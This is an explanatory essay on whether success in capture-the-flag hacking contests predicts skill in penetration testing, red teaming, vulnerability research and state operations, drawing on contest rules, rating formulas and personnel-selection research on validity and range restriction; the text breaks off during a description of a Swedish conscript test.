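# Whether success in hacking contests predicts professional offensive security skill

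## What hacking contests score and which jobs they are said to predict

In a capture the flag (CTF) hacking contest, the organisers build computer systems with deliberate weaknesses, and the players break in to find hidden strings of text, called flags, which they exchange for points. The security conference DEF CON has held a well-known CTF since 1996. Several hundred contests now take place each year, according to *Poster* (Schneider, Neef and Koch, 2026), a look back at twenty years of one Berlin university team. Employers, armed forces and intelligence services recruit from these contests because they expect people who are good at breaking into practice systems to be good at breaking into real ones. Predicting job performance from contest scores is complicated because contests differ in what they reward and offensive security work covers at least four occupations.

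### From the prompt to the flag

In a typical beginner's challenge, the player sees a web address and a short description, perhaps of a small online shop whose manager keeps a private note on the site. The player types unusual characters into the shop's search box, and one of them produces a database error. The error suggests that the site puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, so the player enters a search that the database will treat as an instruction to return every record, including private ones. One line of the results contains the flag, which consists of the contest's name and a phrase in curly brackets. The player copies the flag into the scoring site, which compares it with the stored answer and adds, say, 100 points to the team's total.

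*CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, explains that organisers give flags a standard form so that players know at once when an attack has worked and a program can do the marking. A scoring site normally needs only the right string and the time it arrived, and no person judges the attempt. A clear explanation of the flaw therefore earns nothing extra, and a flag found by an AI agent looks the same as one found by a person. A few organisers do more than check flags. At WCTF, a contest run by the Chinese company Qihoo 360, a technical jury evaluated the solutions in an additional round and awarded bonus points.

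Challenges can be far harder than the shop. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) describes one from the 2019 edition of picoCTF, a free contest that Carnegie Mellon University runs with prizes for American school pupils. Players received a program and two software libraries, and had to corrupt the program's memory despite a protection against that attack, added in a newer version of one library. Of the 18,201 teams that solved at least one problem in that contest, 13 solved all 124.

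### Three formats and their points

The shop puzzle belongs to a jeopardy-style CTF, in which the organisers set separate puzzles in categories such as web, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Such a contest usually lasts 24 to 48 hours. This is the most common format, accounting for over 87% of the 879 events from 2015 to 2020 that Janse van Rensburg and Baker took from CTFtime, a community website that lists contests and ranks teams. Some organisers fix the value of each puzzle in advance. Others lower it as more teams solve the puzzle, using the number of solvers as a measure of difficulty. A San Francisco contest in March 2026, whose rules and results appear on CTFtime's *BSidesSF CTF 2026* (2026), used the second method, so a team's total could drop overnight as other teams solved the same puzzles.

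An attack-defence CTF gives every team an identical virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, running about eight flawed services. Each team looks for the flaws, repairs them on its own machine without breaking the service, and exploits them on the other teams' machines. The organisers' game server plants new flags every round, so teams have to automate their attacks. According to ENOWARS's *Playing a CTF*, the server uses each service as an ordinary customer would and returns later to check that the flag is still in place, but it does not attack anyone. Order of the Overflow's *A New Order for a New Era*, the organisers' rules for the 2018 DEF CON final, gave 40% of the score to stealing flags, 40% to resisting theft and 20% to "king of the hill" tasks, in which teams compete for the best solution to a shared problem. A firm hiring attackers may or may not care about the 40% earned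 by defending.

In an exploit contest, entrants attack current commercial products in which nobody has planted flaws. The best known is Pwn2Own, run by the Zero Day Initiative, a bug-buying programme. The rules for the October 2026 edition in Cork required entrants to use flaws the manufacturer did not know about, against fully patched devices in their normal configuration. Entrants had three attempts of ten minutes each, and the attack had to run from a single command. They find the flaw and write the exploit, the code that takes advantage of it, before the contest, often over months, and use the ten minutes to demonstrate it. More valuable targets earned more points. A remote break-in on an iPhone 17 was worth 30 points and $300,000, and one on an office printer was worth 2 points and $20,000.

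Luck affects the results because the organisers draw the order of play at random. In Cork, the first success against a target normally closed it to everyone else. For the Berlin edition in May, Zero Day Initiative promised in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* to award full points for every unique success, so that an entrant with a bad draw could still win overall. Childs (2026) reported in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* that entrants demonstrated 47 previously unknown flaws and earned $1,298,250. The winner, DEVCORE, took 50.5 points, about twice the runner-up's 25.

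### Team rankings and individual members

A CTF result nearly always belongs to a team, but an employer usually hires one person. Cuevas and colleagues held group interviews with 17 members of the five best picoCTF teams and found that each team divided the problems by specialty, with one member taking cryptography, another web, and so on. Janse van Rensburg and Baker add that members who divide a jeopardy contest this way may hardly work together. Results typically show which problems a team solved but not which member solved them, so players learn this through word of mouth and the solutions that individuals publish.

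Team size varies widely. On-site contests may limit teams to between five and ten people, while some teams enter online contests with 50 or more, and Schneider and colleagues often played with over 40, many of them beginners. In the 2026 qualifying round for DEF CON, a joint Brazilian team of roughly 73 people finished 28th of 686, a result every member can truthfully list on a CV, whatever they contributed. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026), an account by some of the team's members, describes one of its 20 solutions in detail. The puzzle consisted of photographs of paper strips covered in the raw bytes of network traffic, which many members typed out by hand. The strips lacked the part they needed most, an administrator's login token. One member noticed that a checksum, a number that computers attach to data to detect errors, limited what the missing characters could be. Another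 got an AI agent to infer the exact time of the message, which the calculation required.

World rankings add further layers. CTFtime bases a team's yearly rating on its ten best results, and each result depends on the event's weight, the team's place and its points relative to the winner's. The published figures for the San Francisco contest fit this rule, with a weight of 25:

rating = weight × (team's points ÷ winner's points + 1 ÷ place)

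Sixteen of the 688 teams finished with the same 6,244 points. The team in first place received 25 × (1 + 1) = 50 rating points, and the team in sixteenth place received 25 × (1 + 1/16), or about 26.6. Speed presumably separated them, since picoCTF uses it to rank teams that have solved everything. The weight, here 25, is partly a matter of opinion, because teams vote on it or the site's administrators set it, according to CTFtime's *WTF is CTF?*. The same page describes how players join and leave teams and how teams can merge their results, so players who have since left may have earned some of a team's past results. The formula doesn't adjust for the number of players. In *ctf glicko2*, the programmer niklasb tried to reduce that problem in the 2016 results by comparing only the top teams at each event, assuming that those teams had made a serious effort.

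CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, runs the President's Cup, which scores individuals and teams in separate tracks. Individuals have four hours in each qualifying round, and the top ten in each individual track go to the final. Comparing contest scores with later job performance requires individual results like these or a reliable account of what each team member did.

### Four kinds of work

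A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited search for weaknesses in a client's systems. The tester writes a report that gives each weakness's severity, the evidence for it and a recommended repair. A senior colleague often reviews the report before the client sees it. The client can judge whether the report is clear and the findings are real, but has little way of knowing what the tester missed.

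In red teaming, a team imitates a real attacker with the client's permission. It pursues a goal, such as reaching a bank's payment system, and tries to avoid detection. Few of the client's staff know about the exercise in advance. Afterwards, the team reports the route it took, when the defenders noticed or missed something, and what they should change. Reaching the goal is not enough if the defenders learn nothing. The client's head of security usually judges the work, in some industries together with a regulator.

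Vulnerability research is the search for unknown flaws in software, and often includes writing code that exploits them. Its results are easier to check, because an exploit either works on the target or does not. The manufacturer, or whoever buys the finding, tries to reproduce it. Pwn2Own requires much the same product as the job. A successful entrant must hand over the working exploit and a paper that sets out the preconditions, steps, techniques and faulty code with comments. The organisers disqualify entries that lack the paper. An exploit contest is thus close to a work sample, a test in which the candidate performs part of the job.

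A state operation is an intrusion carried out by or for a government, usually to steal information, gain lasting access to a network, or cause damage. Several specialists normally share the work, and their commanders and the officials who use the intelligence judge it. *Capture the (red) flag* (Cary and Benincasa, 2024), a study of 129 Chinese competitions, links important contests to the Ministry of State Security, the Ministry of Public Security and the People's Liberation Army, and describes them as recruitment channels for the security services. Agencies seldom publish how well their recruits went on to perform, so outsiders can observe the recruiting far more easily than its results.

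### Teaching, attracting and predicting

People who praise hacking contests tend to make three claims without separating them. One is that contests teach. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) argues that they can help school pupils think more like experts, and Schneider and colleagues report that their students find this style of teaching fun and effective. *CTF for education* (2026) is more reserved about jeopardy puzzles, because they normally come without the surrounding system and so leave out several difficulties of working in live environments.

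Another claim is that contests attract people to the field. Cary and Benincasa say China promotes contests partly for this reason, since a well-marketed one may lead a high-school student to consider a cybersecurity degree. The remaining claim is that contest scores predict who will perform well at work, which is the claim an employer relies on when choosing between applicants.

Each claim can be true without the others. If a contest taught all its entrants equally well, employers still could not use the final ranking to decide whom to hire. A contest might draw thousands of able students into the profession but rank them mostly by team size. A contest could also teach its players nothing and still identify the best of them, as an entrance examination may.

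Cary and Benincasa cite a 2023 Chinese white paper that concludes that hacking contests have become one of the most effective ways to assess practical skill. It bases this on the findings that 63% of the institutions surveyed found contests effective for training and that 77% of competing students had started in their first or second year at university. Neither figure is evidence that contests assess skill well, which would require comparing contest scores with later work.

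### How to measure a prediction

The comparison needs a criterion, the measure of job performance that a test is supposed to predict, such as a supervisor's rating or the number of confirmed flaws a researcher finds in a year. The picoCTF teams recruited new members based on their past contest results, which they thought were the best guide available. Their judgment may well be sound, but it was about who would do well in the next contest, and it leaves open how the same people would do in a penetration test.

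Suppose that a firm records the contest scores of 100 applicants, hires all of them, and asks supervisors to rate their work a year later. The correlation between the earlier scores and the later ratings is the predictive validity of the contest for that criterion. To calculate it, the firm expresses each score and each rating as a distance from the average, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), multiplies the two numbers for each person, and averages the products:

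r = average of (standardised contest score × standardised job rating)

The result, the correlation coefficient r, lies between −1 and 1. At 0, the scores don't help in a straight-line prediction of the ratings, and at 1 they determine the ratings exactly. The square of r, called the shared variance, is the proportion of the variance in job ratings that a straight-line prediction from contest scores accounts for. An r of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variance (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), and an r of 0.5 accounts for 25%, which leaves 75% unaccounted for.

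These percentages can make a useful test look worthless. With an r of 0.3, the best estimate for an applicant who scores one standard deviation above average in the contest is a job rating 0.3 standard deviations above average. If scores and ratings follow a joint normal distribution, about 60% of applicants in the top half of the contest will also be in the top half at work, compared with 50% of applicants picked at random. With an r of 0.5, the figure is about 67%. A firm that hires hundreds of people would gain from using a test with either correlation, but an applicant it rejects on the score alone has more reason to complain.

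Firms hire only some of their applicants, and a correlation calculated only among those hired is usually too low, an effect psychologists call range restriction. Each r also applies to only one contest score and one measure of job performance. The same jeopardy ranking could have an r of 0.5 with the number of flaws a researcher finds and an r near zero with clients' opinions of a penetration tester's reports, so a figure for one of the four jobs cannot be assumed to hold for the other three.

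## How a contest score could predict job performance, and how hiring hides the link

Players who do well in hacking contests might also do well at work because they reason quickly, have practised a lot, like the subject enough to keep at it, or have already done part of the job in the contest. The reason matters to an employer because a cheap written test may measure quick reasoning just as well, and an advantage from practice may disappear once the other recruits have had some training.

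### Four routes from a score to work

General ability has the most research behind it. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on hiring and put the correlation between tests of general mental ability and job performance at 0.51 in jobs of medium complexity, 0.58 in professional and managerial jobs, and 0.23 in completely unskilled ones. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the overall figure to 0.31.

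If contests predicted job performance through ability alone, the correlation between contest score and performance would equal the correlation between contest score and ability multiplied by the correlation between ability and performance. The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues could find between different selection methods were around 0.50. If a contest score correlated 0.50 with ability, and ability correlated 0.31 with performance, the score would correlate only about 0.16 with performance. The contest score would add almost nothing for an employer who already used a good ability test.

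Contest players also gain knowledge. Someone who has solved 200 web puzzles may recognise a badly built database command on sight, however quick or slow they are at reasoning. Schmidt and Hunter estimated the correlation between job knowledge tests and performance at 0.48, and Sackett and colleagues estimated it at 0.40. But the knowledge has to fit the job. In the studies behind the lower figure, tests written for the job in question had an average correlation of 0.31 before any correction. The average for all the knowledge tests together was 0.22, because some were poorly matched to the job, such as a mechanical aptitude test for stenographers. Years of cryptography puzzles may likewise be of little use to someone who tests hospital websites.

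A long, voluntary contest also rewards people who are willing to spend many hours on it. Interest and persistence are modestly linked to job performance in general. Sackett and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.19 for conscientiousness, and report 0.17, before correction, for the match between a person's interests and the job. The developers of a Swedish test for conscripts, described in *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* (2022), treat existing computer knowledge partly as an indirect measure of motivation to learn more. But a player who will work all night on a contest may be less motivated by parts of the job, such as writing reports for clients.

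When a contest and a job involve some of the same tasks, as exploit contests and vulnerability research do, the score could predict job performance without reflecting any hidden trait, because the employer has already seen the candidate do some of the work.

### Signs and samples

Psychologists call a score a sign when it points to an underlying trait, and a sample when the tested task is itself part of the job. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) credited the distinction to Goodenough, who drew it in 1950. Wernimont and Campbell applied it to hiring in 1968. *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991) recounts that they objected to the habit of treating tests as "indicators of predispositions to behave in certain ways". They wanted employers to search an applicant's work history for examples of the behaviour the job required, and to set a work sample if there were none. An employer following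 this advice to hire vulnerability researchers would read about the flaws an applicant had already found before looking at any contest ranking.

The same contest score can be a sample of one part of a job and a sign of ability at another. A player who types odd characters into a shop's search box is doing what a penetration tester does. The puzzle doesn't involve explaining the flaw to the shop's owner, so for that part of the job the score is at best a sign of ability or diligence. Samples also reflect traits. According to *Admission testing for higher education*, researchers often assume that sample-based tests draw on the same mixture of cognitive and other traits as the job or course itself. A high correlation between contest scores and job ratings would therefore not show whether the score predicted performance as a sample or as a sign.

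Close overlap between a test and a job doesn't guarantee that the test predicts performance either. Smith describes a 1971 study by Inskeep of sewing machine operators in a shirt factory. In timed tests, the operators aligned and clipped pieces of cloth, threaded a row of needles, and sewed along a set pattern on a slowed-down production machine. These tasks were almost identical to parts of the job, yet the correlations between test scores and piece-rate earnings were −0.02, −0.06 and −0.08. Smith suspects that earnings were a poor measure of performance.

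Another possible reason is the difference between best effort and everyday effort. People tend to work as fast as they can when they know they are being timed for a few minutes, but earnings build up over weeks in which habit and boredom also affect the pace. A CTF lasts a weekend, with teammates at hand and a scoreboard that changes by the hour, while a penetration tester may be working unobserved on the third similar web application of the month. The contest score therefore mostly reflects what a person can do, while a supervisor's rating mostly reflects what they usually do. The two should agree better in jobs with short bursts of intense work than in jobs that depend on steady thoroughness.

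Researchers can also choose a measure of job performance that overlaps too closely with the test. In some of the studies behind a 1982 review of 60 work samples by Robertson and Kandola, the measure was itself a work sample, usually a longer version of the test. The median correlation was 0.49 for manual tasks and 0.75 for decision-making exercises. Smith reports their warning that such figures may show only that two similar tests agree, leaving open how either relates to the job. A study that used CTF scores to predict results in a simulated hacking exercise would have the same weakness.

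### What work samples predict in other jobs

Work-sample tests in other occupations, such as repairing a series of defective electric motors, provide a rough yardstick for contests. Schmidt and Hunter gave work samples a correlation of 0.54 with job performance, the highest of the 19 methods they compared. Sackett and colleagues put it at 0.33. On the older figure, work samples would account for 29% of the variance in performance, and about 68% of applicants in the top half on the test would also be in the top half at work. On the newer figure, those percentages would be 11% and about 61%.

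The newer figure comes from a 2005 review in which Roth and colleagues averaged the correlations from 54 studies and got 0.26. Supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree, which weakens any correlation with their ratings. Reviewers correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which would be 1 if supervisors agreed perfectly. With a reliability of 0.60 for supervisors' ratings and 0.80 for objective measures such as output, the average rises to 0.33.

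The figure for a jeopardy-style CTF may be lower than 0.33, because such a contest samples only part of any of the four jobs. Schmidt and Hunter add that work samples suit only applicants who already know the work. A school pupil's picoCTF score is closer to a sign of aptitude or interest than to a sample of professional work.

An employer who already uses other tests also needs to know how much a new test would improve prediction, which is called its incremental validity. Schmidt and Hunter calculated that adding a work sample to an ability test raised the correlation with performance from 0.51 to 0.63. The gain was only 0.12 because people who do well on one tend to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.38). The same calculation with the revised figures gives a rise from 0.31 to about 0.39. A contest that drew heavily on general ability would add less.

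### Correcting for range restriction

These averages come mostly from people who already had the job. If the employer had used the test to choose them, range restriction would have lowered the correlation. The standard correction is

R = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where r is the correlation among the people hired, u is the standard deviation of test scores among all applicants divided by that among the people hired, and R is the estimated correlation among all applicants. If a firm hires the top half of its applicants on the test alone, the standard deviation of their scores falls to about 0.60 of its original value, so u is 1.67. An observed correlation of 0.30 then becomes about 0.46.

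Psychologists disagree about when to apply this formula. Reviewers usually combine studies of applicants hired on the basis of the test with studies of existing staff who took it only for research. Normally only the applicant studies supply the standard deviation needed to calculate u, but earlier reviewers applied that u to all the studies. Sackett and colleagues argue that this inflated the results. One review of ability tests in Europe raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62 by correcting for range restriction and inconsistent ratings, although 78% of its studies tested existing staff.

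Sackett and colleagues consider a firm that chose its staff by interview, where interview results correlate no more than 0.50 with the test. Unless the firm hired fewer than one in ten applicants, its staff's test scores will have at least 90% of the applicants' standard deviation. The correction would then change the result by less than about 10%, so they prefer to leave it out when they lack the data to do it properly.

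Critics replied that range restriction among existing staff can be much larger. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) accepted that this could happen but thought it uncommon. They cited a 1984 review in which ability tests had an average correlation with performance of 0.34 among existing staff, 0.30 among applicants when the firm had ignored the test, and 0.26 when it had used the test to hire. In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) object that the revised ranking of methods compares corrected figures with uncorrected ones. They want reviewers to correct the figures for every method in the same way.

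The fall from 0.54 to 0.33 for work samples comes from the newer studies, not from this dispute. Schmidt and Hunter had no data to correct their figure for range restriction, and Sackett and colleagues did not correct theirs because 53 of the 54 newer studies had tested existing staff. A 10% correction would raise 0.33 only to about 0.36. Bobko and colleagues' objection is stronger against comparisons between methods, such as Sackett and colleagues' figures of 0.33 for work samples and 0.42 for structured interviews.

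The extent of range restriction in contest scores depends on how the firm hired. It may be severe if the firm recruits from the top of a CTF scoreboard, so a weak correlation between contest scores and job performance among those recruits is poor evidence against contests. If the firm gives a CTF to testers it hired by interview, range restriction is probably too slight to explain a weak correlation.

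### An invented firm

The formula assumes the firm chose people by test score alone. Most firms weigh several things, which can distort the correlation in ways the formula doesn't correct.

In an invented firm, job performance depends equally on contest skill, C, and on everything else that matters at work, W, such as writing clearly and being patient with clients. Among applicants, C and W are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Performance is

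P = (C + W) / √2

Dividing by √2 gives P a standard deviation of 1 as well. The correlation between C and P among all applicants is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is far higher than anyone could expect from a real contest.

Suppose the firm can measure both qualities perfectly and hires the top 10% on C + W. It has chosen the best possible staff, yet the correlation between contest skill and performance among them is only 0.38. If it overvalues contests and hires the top 10% on 2C + W, the correlation is almost exactly zero. With stricter selection it becomes negative:

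| Share of applicants hired | Correlation among staff hired on C + W | Correlation among staff hired on 2C + W |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Top 5% | 0.35 | −0.09 |
| Top 1% | 0.30 | −0.26 |

Two applicants who are barely hired show why. To be in the top 10% on 2C + W, an applicant needs a total of about 2.87. A contest star with C = 2 can reach it with W = −1.13, well below average, and will perform at 0.61. An applicant with a modest C of 0.5 needs W = 1.87 and will perform at 1.67. The firm has set a lower standard for its contest stars in everything except contests. Under the C + W rule, any two applicants who were barely hired would have the same total and so would perform equally well.

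Let v be the variance of the firm's selection score among the people it hires, as a fraction of the variance among all applicants. Under the 2C + W rule, the covariance of C and P among staff is (6v − 1)/√50, so their correlation is negative when v is below one sixth. If the firm hires the top 10% of applicants, v is 0.169 and the correlation is still slightly positive. If it hires the top 5%, v falls to 0.138 and the correlation is negative.

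The correction formula is exact if the firm hires the top 10% on C alone. The correlation among staff is again 0.38, u is 2.43, and the formula returns 0.71. If the firm hires on C + W instead, the standard deviation of C shrinks less, so u is only 1.31 and the formula returns 0.47. The formula also can't correct the sign of a negative r, because everything else in it is positive.

Contest scores help the firm choose good people even though they don't correlate with performance among the people it hires. Staff hired as the top 10% on 2C + W perform on average 1.66 standard deviations above the average applicant, close to the 1.75 that the ideal rule achieves. If the firm dropped contests because of the zero correlation and hired the top 10% on W alone, the average would fall to 1.24.

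A negative correlation among staff can come from a useful contest that the firm overvalued or from a worthless one. If contest skill had no effect on performance, so that P depended on W alone, hiring the top 10% on 2C + W would still produce a correlation of −0.63 between C and P among staff. To distinguish the two cases, an analyst needs to know how the firm made its hiring decisions or have data on the people it turned away.

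### Norvig's remark about Google

The best-known claim that contests predict poor work concerns programming contests, in which people write short programs against the clock. *Berksons paradox* (2015) quotes Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, as saying in a lecture that winning one was "actually a negative factor for performing well on the job". The finding came from applying machine learning to Google's hiring data, and it surprised Norvig. He suggested that contest winners were used to producing solutions fast and moving on, while the job rewarded working slowly and getting things right.

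The programmer Erik Bernhardsson offered a different explanation in *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015). He simulated applicants whose contest skill had a slight positive correlation with job performance. When the simulated company hired perfectly, the correlation among its staff was still almost 0.2. The correlation became negative when the company gave contests too much weight, and positive again when he reduced that weight. Because every measure of an applicant is noisy, he thought employers should give some weight to any measure, contests included, that correlates positively with performance.

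His explanation requires that Google overvalued contests, and there is some testimony that it did. Bartholomew Furrow, a former engineering lead for Google's contest, Code Jam, wrote in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017) that Google hired him as an intern after one phone interview, when he had a physics degree, no experience and a good Code Jam result. Furrow was clearly attached to contests, but the problems he describes in the study do not depend on his opinion of them. He says the model recorded whether employees had taken part in contests but not how well they had done, so the winner of a major international contest got the same label as someone who had lost a regional round. If he is right, the study could not have shown anything about winners in particular.

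Furrow also says the model's individual weights meant little because many of the characteristics it used overlapped. A model that already counts a computer science degree and high test scores might give contests a negative weight just to offset some double counting. He says senior engineers criticised the study heavily and Google soon ended the project, but warns that this part is hearsay.

Norvig later withdrew the claim, explaining that the correlation had held in a small initial data set and disappeared when Google gathered more data. He concluded that anyone who examines many rare events will find some false correlations and can invent a story for each. Suppose that 5 of a company's 1,000 employees had won a contest, and that contest winners on average perform as well as other employees. The average rating of five people varies by chance with a standard deviation 1/√5, or about 0.45,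 times that of individual ratings. The five winners would therefore average at least that far below the company mean about one time in six. If the model included 50 characteristics this rare, about eight would look equally bad by chance.

The retraction weakens both Norvig's and Bernhardsson's explanations, because there may have been no lasting negative correlation to explain. Bernhardsson's simulation still shows how hiring can create one. Norvig gave no figure for the larger data set, so contests may have had a weak positive correlation with performance at Google, or none. The invented firm shows that a contest score can be useful even if its correlation with performance among employees is weak or absent.

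Champions can also disappoint without a negative correlation between contest scores and job performance. *Why the tails come apart* points out that when two qualities correlate imperfectly, the people at the very top of one are seldom at the very top of the other. If contest scores correlated with job performance at 0.33, the revised figure for work-sample tests, a champion who scored three standard deviations above average would be expected to get a job rating about one standard deviation above average. The champion would still be a good hire, but colleagues who expected the best engineer on staff might remember them as a failure.

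The firm in the earlier example hired all 100 of its applicants. A firm that cannot hire everyone can still limit these distortions by hiding contest results from the people who hire and later rate its staff. It also needs enough recruits to measure the correlation reliably. With 100 people and a true correlation of zero, chance alone will often produce a measured correlation anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2, a range that covers much of the difference between a worthless test and a useful one.

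## What studies have measured about performance in cyber training and work

Google compared its engineers' contest history with their job performance. No published study appears to have done the same for CTFs and offensive security work, using either individual scores or records of who took part. An unpublished study could exist, because armed forces that recruit from contests have both the scores and later assessments of their recruits, and they have good reasons not to publish either.

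There is little evidence about what makes people good at security work. *The Future Cybersecurity Workforce* (Dawson and Thomson, 2018) reviewed the abilities such work requires and reported a "paucity of quantitative assessment." *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* (2022), written by the developers of the Swedish conscript test, compared four British and American aptitude tests for security staff. It found only one with public evidence that it predicted performance on security tasks, and that evidence consisted of course grades.

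The most relevant studies either survey contest players without measuring their work, or measure performance in work and training but don't include contest scores. They are more useful to an employer who hires based on contest rankings the more closely their tests resemble capture-the-flag (CTF) contests and the performance they measure resembles offensive security work.

### Contest players in security jobs

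*Self-efficacy in Cybersecurity Tasks and its Relationship with Cybersecurity Competition* (Wee, Bashir and Memon, 2016) surveyed people who had entered the CTF at New York University's Cyber-Security Awareness Week (CSAW), which attracts over 10,000 entrants a year. Of the 195 people who gave usable answers, 88 had security jobs. Respondents rated their confidence in 20 tasks, from backing up data to reverse engineering and writing exploits, and looked up and reported their contest score. Those in security jobs also rated their job satisfaction and how well they fitted in with their employer.

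Confidence in the 20 tasks correlated 0.24 with contest score, 0.32 with job satisfaction and 0.37 with fit. General self-confidence was almost unrelated to contest score (−0.05) but correlated 0.33 with job satisfaction, so people who feel capable may be happier in any job.

The first two correlations do not show that contest scores predict success at work. Wee and colleagues did not measure job performance, and they did not report the correlation between contest scores and job satisfaction. The two correlations with confidence, 0.24 and 0.32, would allow it to be anywhere from −0.84 to almost 1. If confidence were the only thing connecting contest scores with job satisfaction, it would be 0.24 × 0.32, or about 0.08.

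The contest in this study was a real CTF, but scores were recorded for teams, which averaged five members and had as many as 43. The criterion is also a poor measure of offensive skill, because a satisfied employee may be bad at the job and a security job may consist entirely of maintaining firewalls. The survey collected all its data at once, so a good job may have made people confident, rather than confidence leading to a good job. Finalists were somewhat more likely than other entrants to say that contests had been a major factor in their career decisions (a correlation of 0.20). This is evidence that contests attract people to the field, but it doesn't show that scores predict performance.

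### Matching puzzles to job descriptions

Contest organisers can also compare the tasks in a contest with the tasks in a job. The National Cyber League, a contest for American students, began doing this about ten years ago. The slides in *Score! Mapping the National Cyber League Competition Tasks* describe a project to match the league's contests and practice exercises with a "job performance model" of security testing from the National Board of Information Security Examiners. Such a model separates the tasks that everyone in a job must master from those that distinguish beginners from experts. In an earlier model, for people who respond to advanced attacks, the board listed 83 fundamental tasks and 20 indicators of progress from novice to master.

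According to the slides, these are the tasks that "should best predict job performance". This is a hypothesis, and the project had no data on contestants' later job performance. A good match would show that the league covers the right subjects. But in Inskeep's 1971 study, timed tests for sewing machine operators also matched the job closely but did not predict the operators' earnings.

A Dutch team found it difficult to match contest challenges to job skills. For *Effectiveness of CTF education*, a report on the website of the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, Meinsma, Barjas and colleagues (2022) ran the same three-day jeopardy contest for two groups of students. It had 18 beginners' challenges, each paired with a quiz question on the same topic. The team tried to link every challenge and question to the NICE framework, an American catalogue of the knowledge and skills that security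 jobs require. Its entries were so general that the team often had to settle for "knowledge of fundamental cyber concepts, principles, limitations, and effects", which would apply to almost any security job.

The team had also hoped to measure how much the players learned. More than 100 accounts took part, but only 36 players agreed to let the researchers use their data, too few for any correlations. The researchers saw no clear improvement over the three days, and players solved more on the first day than on the third. Players' descriptions of their own level did not match their results. Some self-described beginners did as well as average players, and some average players beat experienced ones. This fits the weak correlation of 0.24 between confidence and contest score in the CSAW survey, and is a reason not to use confidence as a measure of skill. The Dutch contest was a CTF, though an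 easy one, and the study ended when the contest did, so it did not compare players' results with their performance at work.

### Written tests and course grades

Most of the available correlations come from armed forces, which test every recruit and train large classes. The best-studied test is the US Air Force's Cyber Test, a short multiple-choice test of knowledge about networks, computers, security and programming. For *Development of a Cyber/Information Technology Knowledge Test*, Trippe, Moriarty and colleagues (2014) gave an early version to students at the start of eight Air Force and Navy technical courses and compared scores with final grades for the 1,127 students who had both. They made the same comparison for several other tests, including the Armed Forces Qualification Test, the verbal and mathematical test that all the US services use for enlistment.

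| Test | Correlation with final grade, as measured | After correction for range restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Forces Qualification Test | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Cyber Test | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Pattern reasoning | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Electronics knowledge | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Background questionnaire | 0.19 | 0.37 |

The measured correlations in the first column apply to students the services had already selected using enlistment tests, while the corrected ones apply to applicants in general. Later researchers tend to quote the corrected figures, 0.64 and 0.73, but the measured ones are closer to the situation of a security firm choosing among applicants who all know a good deal about computers. With a correlation of 0.37, about 62% of those in the top half on the test would also be in the top half of the class, compared with about 72% at 0.64.

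The general test predicted grades better than the Cyber Test, both as measured and after correction. Adding the Cyber Test to the general test raised the correlation with grades by about 0.05 as measured and about 0.02 after correction. A firm that hires five testers a year would not notice a gain of 0.02, but Trippe and colleagues argue that it can be worthwhile in a programme that selects very large numbers of people.

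The Cyber Test's correlation also varied by course. The lowest, 0.15, was for network intelligence analysts, whose course was perhaps the closest of the eight to state operations. The highest, 0.46, was for people learning to run computer systems. There were only 79 analysts, too few to conclude that the test works less well for their job.

After the Navy changed its course for cryptologic technicians who specialise in networks, the researchers tested another 118 trainees. Among the 76 who graduated, the Cyber Test correlated 0.39 with average marks. The correlation was 0.46 when the researchers included trainees who had failed, using their marks up to that point. Studies that include only people who passed a course or kept a job are likely to understate a test's value in the same way. In the full group, adding the Cyber Test to the general test raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.52, a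 much larger gain than in the eight earlier courses.

The Cyber Test is very different from a CTF. Test-takers don't attack anything, and the category its developers labelled "offensive methods" covers topics such as encryption and decryption. The developers intended the test partly as an indirect measure of interest and motivation, not as proof of skill. Most of the students were learning to operate equipment such as ground radios and satellite links, so the study's criterion was also far from offensive work. The study supports the idea that technical knowledge helps people through technical courses, which is one way a contest score could predict later performance.

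The Air Force's course for cyber operators is much closer to offensive work. In *What makes Air Force cyber warfare training hard?*, Saner, Bloomfield and Campbell compared students' education and enlistment test scores with their progress. Students with higher verbal and mathematical scores were more likely to finish. Those with more education, or higher scores on tests of reasoning and of mechanical and scientific knowledge, were less likely to need remedial teaching. A combination of mathematics, science and electronics scores predicted grades in the hardest parts of the course, Windows and Linux.

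The researchers' poster gives the direction of these relationships but not their size. Completion is also a weak criterion because 92% of students completed the course. If test scores follow a normal distribution, even a test that ranked every student perfectly could correlate only about 0.55 with passing, because passing does not distinguish among the 92% who passed. None of the tests resembled a CTF, and none was mainly about computer security. Saner and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the Air Force should select on both ability and knowledge, because students who already knew some of the material had an advantage.

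### The Swedish conscripts

The Swedish test separates ability from knowledge more clearly. One part has 38 questions on reasoning, mathematics, spotting errors and analysis, and the other has 36 on subjects such as networks, programming and encryption. In 2020, 62 candidates took it on paper. The armed forces chose 30 of them for training, partly based on the results, and 27 finished about a year later.

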